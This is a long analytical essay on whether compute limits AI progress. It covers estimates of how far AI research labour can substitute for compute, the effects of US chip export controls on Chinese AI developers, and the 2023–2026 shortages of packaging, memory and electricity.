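The last figure is a best guess, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. The estimates from a period of growing compute probably overstate what developers would gain if their compute stayed fixed. Those from small experiments leave out post-training, the source of much recent progress.

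### Whether AI researchers would run short of compute

AI research needs both ideas and experiments. If AI models supplied much more research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, the effect on progress would depend on whether careful thought could replace many experiments or new ideas had to wait for compute to test them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

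*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the hiring and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily.

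Whitfill and Wu then considered that an experiment may have to be nearly as large as a frontier training run for researchers to learn anything useful from it. Frontier models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though compute has become cheaper. When they counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

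The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Developers do seem to need large experiments, but not for everything. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." But developers already learn a lot from small runs, and AI researchers might get better at predicting which results will hold at larger scale.

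Cunningham and colleagues address the dispute by examining a feedback loop in which better models increase research effort, more effort improves methods, and better methods produce better models. They ask when this loop would make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. Given their estimates of the other links in the loop, this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

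The actual figure seems to have been below the threshold. In early 2025 AI had no clear benefit for productivity, but in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period, so the reported increase works out to about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is still too high. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

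Anthropic's staff have since informally estimated the increase at about twelvefold, which brings the threshold closer. But that estimate is for newer, more capable models, so comparing it with the old 16 points overstates the gain per point. Staff are also describing their own work, which is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

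Their calculation assumes that better methods help equally at any scale, but Gundlach and colleagues deny this. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which a method helps only if the developer has enough compute to exploit it. AI researchers could then discover excellent methods, but capability would stop rising until the developer obtained more chips.

Others expect the limits to be weaker. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. Patel and Han relay a related point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying out different filters. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho takes a middle position, expecting AI to speed up its own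 development but thinking that compute will be a strong constraint. Ho gives only about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain from better methods and data within a year.

AI labour also runs on chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company with a fixed supply of chips must choose between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments. More efficient models ease this tradeoff, because the same chips can run more copies. Still, a limit on compute also limits AI research labour, which it never did for human labour. Limiting compute would therefore slow AI progress more than the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues implies, since in that calculation labour keeps growing when growth in compute slows.

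An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute, and compare how much progress they make. An easier alternative would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

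## Chip export controls on China

The closest thing to such an experiment at the scale of countries began in October 2022, when the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If compute matters, Chinese models should have fallen further behind American ones since then. The experiment is messy because Chinese companies have obtained many restricted chips anyway, they learn from American models, and their government has kept out chips that the US would have let them buy.

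### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the first rule banned the export to China of any AI chip at least as capable as the A100, released in 2020 by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The rule had two criteria, arithmetic performance and the speed of the links between chips. Fast links matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results.

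Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100, with slower links but roughly the same arithmetic performance. BIS restricted those too in October 2023 and set much stricter limits on arithmetic performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic performance of its best chip at the time but very fast memory, so it was good for running finished models but poor for training new ones.

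ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the compute Chinese customers bought legally under each set of rules. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the arithmetic performance of one H100.

| Period | Main chips on legal sale | H100-equivalents bought | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 63,000 | 2,600 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 155,000 | 13,000 |
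| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 245,000 | 14,000 |

China's legal purchases therefore kept rising under the first two rules, although the last row consists mostly of chips unsuited to training. The controls limited those purchases only relative to the rest of the world, which was buying far more.

In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and a BIS rule in January 2026 allowed licences case by case. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

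Few of them have arrived. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had each received roughly 10,000. An H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong represent more compute than all the legal purchases in the table. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* instead describes a deliberate sacrifice to make China self-reliant. That explanation looks more plausible after another year of refusals during a shortage. Either way, the US controls are not the only cause of the shortage.

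Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres linked to share work count as one, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. To stop diversion, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies.

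### The controls on chipmaking tools

A second set of controls limits China's ability to make its own AI chips. The most important restricted tools are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the most advanced of these machines and so remains limited to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre process, which was used to make Nvidia's A100 chip in 2020.

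*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at this level work, compared with about 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. US rules also bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Since December 2024, the rules have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip.

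The tool controls have leaked as well. McGuire writes that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910C, which contains two dies. Those chips contain about 1.9 million dies in total, so TSMC could have made all of them. McGuire raises the same possibility. If it is true, we could infer little about what China's own factories can do from its apparent production so far.

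Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's chip output, measured by computing power, at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's software is also a problem. Blablová and Rahman describe its programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and note that many Chinese teams run finished models on Huawei chips but save their Nvidia chips for training.

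### How much compute China lost

ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies could use in early 2026 by adding up four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
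| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The two largest uncertainties are about smuggled and rented compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in court cases and press investigations to have gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025, and adjusts for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each. The combined median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of the compute physically in China.

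Other evidence supports an estimate of this size. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Juniewicz interprets the difference as probable smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is close to the power that all of OpenAI's chips drew at the end of 2025.

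Smuggling also grew as the legal routes closed. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute smuggled into China are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, the year in which the H20 needed a licence. Smugglers may have brought in about twice as much compute in 2025 as all the H20s Nvidia ever sold to China provide. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a researcher who thinks smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, though smugglers may have got better at hiding it. Prices for restricted chips in China have risen, which suggests that supply has tightened. In November 2026 the US blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, along with six other firms in Southeast Asia.

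There is very little hard data on how much compute Chinese companies rent. A person familiar with the purchases of large technology companies estimated that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents 60 to 70% of its compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯被曝削减亏损业务 为明年采购芯片和扩充算力腾资源* (2026), a Chinese news report. Distance probably doesn't make chips rented abroad unsuitable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests it does. The chips mainly need fast links to one another, and a developer in Beijing can start the run remotely. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

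The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made. That is a ratio of about 7:1. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the ratio is probably growing. China's share was 18% by number of chips, but many of those chips were weak. Older estimates in Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*, range from about 5:1 to as much as 10:1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

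Chinese companies would have bought less than American ones even without controls, so these figures don't measure how much China lost. A rough estimate can start from Nvidia's revenue, 20 to 25% of which came from China before the controls. If Chinese developers had the same share of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have had 4 to 5 million. They had about 2.8 million, so they lost something like 30 to 45%. Without the rented chips, which the November rule now threatens, the loss would be 55 to 65%.

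Given the range of ChinaTalk's total, the loss so far could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds. Nvidia's revenue also included gaming chips, and China's share might have fallen anyway when American companies began spending heavily on data centres. But the controls probably took away a substantial part of China's compute, while leaving it with far more than the rules were meant to allow.

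### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A US government evaluation in May 2026 found a gap of about eight months. Researchers at Stanford, by contrast, found Chinese and American models almost level on a leaderboard where people vote on chat models' answers.

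The measures give different results mainly because they test different things. People who vote on chat answers mostly ask everyday questions, and once several models answer those well, the votes depend on style as much as ability. A trailing model can therefore match the leader on a chat leaderboard while remaining well behind on difficult mathematics or long programming tasks, which count for much more in the other two measures. Seven or eight months is the more useful figure for judging how much compute matters.

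Even that gap is small given the difference in compute. If compute triples every year, a country with one-seventh as much is about 21 months behind on compute. The difference in training runs is larger still. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, used about one-sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out three months earlier, and a fifth as much as GPT-4, from March 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5 and 126 for GPT-4. Although some of these compute figures are speculative, Chinese developers have clearly got much more capability from each unit of compute than American developers did when they first reached the same level.

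### Did the lag grow as the controls tightened?

If the controls caused the lag, it should have grown as they became stricter, perhaps after a year or so, since developers need time to produce models with new chips. Epoch AI's scores allow a crude test for 2025 and 2026. The table compares the best Chinese model at each date with the best American one. The last column shows how many months earlier the best American model had passed the Chinese score.

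| Date | Leading Chinese model | Its score | Best American score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 145.3 | 147.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 December 2025 | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 154.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| End of May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | about 159 | almost 8 | 6.3 |

Chinese models' lag was unusually short in July 2025, almost three years after the first controls and 21 months after the second round. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new rule added to the lag. The lag then more than doubled in the second half of 2025, after the US and China had both cut off supplies of the H20. This timing is consistent with a delayed effect of the controls, but the lag fell back to about its long-run average by May 2026, even though few H200s had reached Chinese developers.

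Chance could explain the whole pattern. The scores are uncertain by several points, and a single release can change the gap a great deal. At the start of May 2025 the best Chinese model was 7.4 points behind, and less than three months later, after two releases, the gap was 2.2.

The trend in China's lag also depends on whether it is measured in months or in capability points. Chinese developers have remained seven months behind the frontier, but because the frontier has moved faster since September 2024, that lag now amounts to 8 points, compared with 3.5 before. An advocate of the controls can reasonably argue that the larger capability gap is what matters for security, but the acceleration that produced it came from American research, not from the controls.

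A developer can be further behind than Chinese developers for reasons unrelated to export controls. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia chips freely, but its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 in May 2025, below the 139.3 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had scored in January. Medium 3 was a mid-sized model from a company with much less money than its American rivals, so the comparison is weak evidence of what China would have achieved without controls.

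### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers themselves say they are short of compute. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called a lack of compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its December 2025 model, V3.2.

The clearest case of a delay is at Tencent, which owns WeChat. In August 2026, Tang Daosheng, the head of its cloud business, wrote in an internal publication that a severe shortage of compute had slowed the training of its Hunyuan models (郑, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*, 2026). On 18 November, the company's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it faced limits both on renting compute and on building its own, and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer (钛媒体, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, 2026). Tencent had released a major version about every two months that year (凤凰网科技, *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间*, 2026), so outsiders will be able to tell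 if the next one is late.

Lau spoke one day before the remote-access rule took effect, so the delay was a forecast. Since Tang had complained of the same shortage three months earlier, the rule can't have been its only cause. Companies that have fallen behind also have a motive to blame chips rather than their own research. Still, Tencent's spending supports its complaint. Its capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 166 billion yuan, 179% more than a year earlier, and it reportedly plans to cut some loss-making businesses to pay for more chips.

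Other companies have reported similar trouble. According to EconoTimes, Z.ai has postponed its next model because of the new restrictions, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Alibaba also intends to train its next model on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. If Alibaba's model is good and comes out on time, it will be some of the best evidence yet that developers can work around the controls.

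### Other explanations for the lag

Chinese companies also have less money. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. McGuire attributes the low spending to the controls, since there is little point in building data centres without chips to fill them. Tencent's experience in 2026 supports this explanation, because it nearly tripled its spending and still couldn't get enough compute, so money was not its main constraint. Money probably matters more for smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no large business to subsidise their research.

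Three other factors make the lag shorter than the shortage of compute would suggest. The first to take effect was stockpiling. SCMP's *Chip war* (2024) reports that China's imports of chips of all kinds rose by almost 15% in the first eleven months of 2024 as companies bought ahead of new sanctions. Chips that developers bought in 2023 and 2024 still work, which may have delayed the effect of the controls. But a stockpile soon matters less when the leaders triple their compute every year. By early 2026, all the A800s and H800s that China bought made up less than 1% of the world's compute.

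Scarcity may also have forced Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Lau told investors that Tencent's computing efficiency was rising quickly each year, and DeepSeek is known for software designed to get the most out of limited hardware. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1, from May 2025, had the same score as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released three months earlier, but used about one-eighth of the training compute. This doesn't show that the shortage caused the efficiency, because American developers also improve their methods every year and have a strong incentive to save on compute, their largest expense.

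Distillation could explain much of the same result. It gives a follower worked solutions to hard problems without the compute-intensive experiments and reinforcement learning needed to discover them, so it can partly replace chips. No one has published a good measurement of how much it shortens China's lag. The AI Futures Project offers an indirect clue. It judges that if the American frontier stopped advancing, China would take longer to reach it than its present lag suggests.

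Distillation also confounds the comparison between the two countries, and the comparison will be no clearer at the end of 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are closing off the methods that Chinese rivals have relied on, just as the US government is closing off access to rented chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which restriction was responsible.

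The controls probably account for one to six months of the seven-month lag, although the estimate of lost compute behind this range is itself very rough. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where compute alone drives progress, a permanent loss of 30 to 45% of compute delays a developer by about four to six months if compute triples every year. But a model of this kind also predicts a lag of around 21 months from the seven-to-one compute ratio, three times the actual lag. If distillation, efficiency and borrowed ideas reduce the effect of the controls by the same factor, the controls have delayed Chinese developers by only one or two months.

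### Whether the controls worked

McGuire makes the strongest case for the controls, arguing that chips are the one part of AI in which China doesn't match or surpass the United States, and that it is falling further behind in them. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and under the companies' own plans they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chips even had less processing power than its existing 910C. On this view, the United States should respond to Chinese developers remaining close by tightening the controls and stopping the leaks. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

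Critics answer that Chinese models stayed within months of the frontier through four years of restrictions, so the controls had little effect on capability, whatever their effect on chip supply. They also argue that the controls will backfire by creating a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long made this argument, though he has an obvious commercial interest in it. ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026) reports a similar view from Lau of Tencent, who expects the ban on renting to hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives.

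Some evidence supports the claim about domestic chips. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025, though they measured speed differently from McGuire. But China closed part of that gap before October 2022, and in its 2017 national plan the government had already named AI hardware as a weakness to overcome. Even without the controls, China would have tried to build its own chip industry, though perhaps with less urgency and fewer willing customers.

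How many AI chips Huawei can make is disputed, and the answer depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, without which a die is useless for AI. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month with less than half its advanced capacity. This does not refute McGuire, who cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. The tool and memory controls therefore seem to be working for now, while the chip controls are evaded more often. If Chinese companies learn to make enough memory, Huawei's output could rise quickly.

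IFP also disputes the claim that controls hand the market to Huawei. It argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to serve that market, and that the Chinese government will steer customers to domestic suppliers whatever the US sells. The H200s in Hong Kong support the second point. The government could relieve the shortage by letting in 600,000 chips, so the shortage is partly its own choice.

Rhodium Group modelled how looser or stricter controls would affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute by 2030. In the first scenario, the US lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. The US has seven times China's compute in 2027, and by 2030 this falls to five times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or three times if it grows fast. In the second, the US enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and the H200 chip. This raises the 2027 ratio from six to twelve,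 and the 2030 ratio is seventeen if Chinese production grows slowly, or five if it grows fast.

Strict controls leave China further behind at any given rate of growth in Chinese production. But if Huang is right that strict controls cause fast growth and open trade would keep growth slow, both policies lead to a ratio of five to one in 2030. The controls would then give only a temporary advantage, though that may be enough for someone who thinks the next two or three years will be decisive.

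### A follower's delay

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, so the controls have delayed China without delaying the frontier, even if they account for six months of China's seven-month lag. But they affect how long American companies could pause without being overtaken, which is why some supporters of a slowdown also want tighter controls.

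The controls may even have sped up frontier development slightly, because when chips are scarce, those that Nvidia can't sell in China can go to American customers. If China would otherwise have had 20 to 25% of the world's AI compute instead of 10%, and the difference would have come entirely out of the American share, American companies would have had between a seventh and a fifth less compute. That is equal to about two months of growth if compute triples every year. This estimate is an upper limit, since Nvidia and TSMC would have made more chips for a larger market, and American developers would have used many of the extra chips to serve customers rather than to train models. A tighter supply of chips for everyone, including frontier developers, would not have this effect.

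## Shortages of chips, memory and electricity

Frontier developers have wanted more compute than they could get for most of the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The bottleneck was first a late step in chipmaking, then electricity, and by 2026 memory and factory space at TSMC. If capability depends on compute, these shortages should have slowed progress at the frontier. They clearly changed who got chips and what customers paid, but it is much harder to show that they delayed any capability.

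### From the factory to the training run

TSMC prints the circuits of AI processors onto silicon discs called wafers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make DRAM, the working memory in computers, and stack it to produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC then joins processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into a data centre, which needs cooling and a lot of electricity. A company that lacks any one of these can't use the rest.

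| Link | Time needed to add capacity |
|---|---|
| Processor factories | Two to four years, sometimes longer |
| Memory factories | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | A year or more to expand existing lines, about four years for a new plant |
| Data-centre construction | About two years for a one-gigawatt site |
| Grid connection | Months to several years, depending on the local grid |
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to three months |

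*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the factory times, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the construction time. The best guide for packaging is TSMC's expansion after 2023. TechSpot reported that TSMC planned to double its packaging output within a year, while a new plant costing nearly $3 billion would open only by 2027.

Because factories take so long to build, the shortage of 2026 stems from investment decisions made in 2023 and 2024. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in those years than in 2022, although spending on AI chips was already rising fast. Memory makers were losing money after overbuilding during the pandemic. As late as January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, admitted he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real. A factory not started in 2023 means fewer chips in 2026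 and fewer new models some months later. A government that tried to slow AI by limiting new factories would face the same delay, whereas a limit on chips already in use would work at once.

### Packaging and electricity, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) identified packaging as the main limit on AI chips and predicted that the shortage would last until the middle of 2024. TSMC expected it to ease only towards the end of 2024 (AnandTech's *TSMC*, 2023). TSMC could then package about 8,000 wafers a month, and Nvidia and AMD took 70 to 80% of that (Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*). It reportedly planned to reach between 14,500 and 16,600 wafers a month by the end of 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*). By early 2026, SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight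 but easing".

Yet the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, much faster than it has since. A shortage only means that buyers want more than makers can supply, so supply can grow very fast during one. Shortages make poor natural experiments because the AI boom causes both the shortages and much of the progress. Comparing years with and without shortages therefore reveals little about how shortages affect progress.

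According to CNAS, electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. The largest sites now need about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Microsoft still named energy as its main worry in late 2025, but a few months later OpenAI's executives said their bottleneck had moved from power to chips. The power shortage may have contributed to the chip shortage that followed, because a company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

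Despite these constraints, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, slightly above the trend.

Growth in the size of the largest AI data centre may pause after Colossus 2. The next larger site in Epoch AI's list of known projects is a Google DeepMind data centre with 2 million H100-equivalents, due in October 2027. The trend line reaches that size around March of that year. But two much larger sites should open within three months of the Google one, so the list suggests a lull of about half a year rather than a lasting slowdown. Companies may also expand existing sites faster than planned, as SpaceXAI did at Colossus 2.

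### The memory shortage

Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Rojas (2026) reports that a basic memory chip for laptops reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly record in a row. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%. The average price was therefore about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier, but the increase had brought little extra supply.

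AI is the main reason memory is scarce. By 2026 it accounted for most of the demand for DRAM, and a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Each new generation of AI chips also carries more high-bandwidth memory. Makers of phones and personal computers suffered first, and analysts expected their markets to shrink by 13% and 11% respectively in 2026. Among AI companies, Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

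Processors were scarce too. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for TSMC's most advanced production was about three times what the company could supply. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, called TPUs. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because packaging capacity was short. This is one of the few published figures for how much a shortage reduced a leading developer's chip supply. TPU output was still growing fast. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

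Wei expected the supply of processors to meet demand in 2027. The memory shortage will probably last longer. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Micron expects the shortage to worsen through 2028 (Swain 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Both companies sell memory and benefit when customers hurry to sign long contracts, but their forecasts are believable because factories take a long time to build.

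### Local moratoria and the war in the Gulf

Some local governments have stopped approving data centres, usually because residents worry about electricity, water or noise. St. Charles, Missouri, for example, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025. Such a ban mostly affects projects that have not started, so it would reduce compute about two years later. Developers can also often build elsewhere. When Singapore paused approvals from 2019 to 2022, much of the construction moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI lists a single site there with the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in January 2026.

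Moratoria have therefore probably had little effect on frontier AI development so far, though they could matter more if they spread to most of the places with spare electricity. Moving a project also takes time, and a region that already has power lines and fibre is hard to replace.

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is closer to an outside shock, because the AI boom did not cause it. Qatar is a major exporter of helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and of liquefied natural gas, which Taiwan burns to generate much of its electricity. A long interruption to either supply could hurt TSMC and the Korean memory makers.

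The production figures show no collapse. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached a new high between July and September, and even allowing for the months that wafers take to pass through a factory, TSMC made many of those chips after the war had started. CNAS, writing ten weeks into the war, attributed the shortage to AI demand and the chipmakers' earlier caution. Such rapid growth could easily hide higher energy and helium costs or a modest loss of output, but not a large loss.

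### Who went without

When chips are scarce, the richest buyers can usually still get them. Renting an H100 cost more in early 2026 than several years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic caused much of the increase.

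Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 1 had belonged to a competing frontier developer that was behind, so the deal moved existing chips to a company near the front without adding to the world's compute. That may have sped up frontier development.

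AI developers can't always get more chips by paying more. TSMC reserves some capacity for Apple and other long-standing customers, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapses. Long contracts commit much of the rest. Developers can outbid other industries only for capacity those industries still use. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. Phone makers could still lose processor capacity to AI, but more packaging required new production lines, and more high-bandwidth memory required wafers that would otherwise have become ordinary DRAM.

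The same limit will eventually apply to the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply, so a shortage in 2030 could slow frontier development much more than an equally severe one in 2026.

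### Customers before research

A developer that runs short of compute must choose between serving its customers and supplying its researchers. It can limit customers' use within hours, but a large training run is harder to interrupt because it needs many chips together for weeks or months. In March 2026 Anthropic made many subscribers use up their allowance faster at busy times of day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company was limiting the use of its products and holding back "new features and models" for lack of compute.

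Memory is another reason why customers may suffer first. A finished model's speed depends heavily on how fast the chip can move data through its memory, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory particularly affects service to users. It also affects some research, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce huge numbers of answers. Demand from users has also been rising faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could serve is growing three- to fourfold. The demand estimate is very uncertain.

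But customers also bring in the money for the next chips, and companies sometimes put them ahead of research. When OpenAI's image generator became hugely popular in March 2025, the company moved "a bunch of compute" from research to serving users. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this "sacrificing the future for the present". This is the best documented case of a shortage taking compute away from frontier research. Brockman did not say how much compute OpenAI moved or for how long, and no one has linked the decision to a delay in a particular model.

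OpenAI's research compute still grew over 2025 as a whole, although the shift towards serving customers may have slowed that growth. Epoch AI estimates that research and training used about half of the company's compute that year, and a larger share in 2024. Total compute quadrupled, so even if the 2024 share had been three-quarters, research compute would have grown about 2.7-fold.

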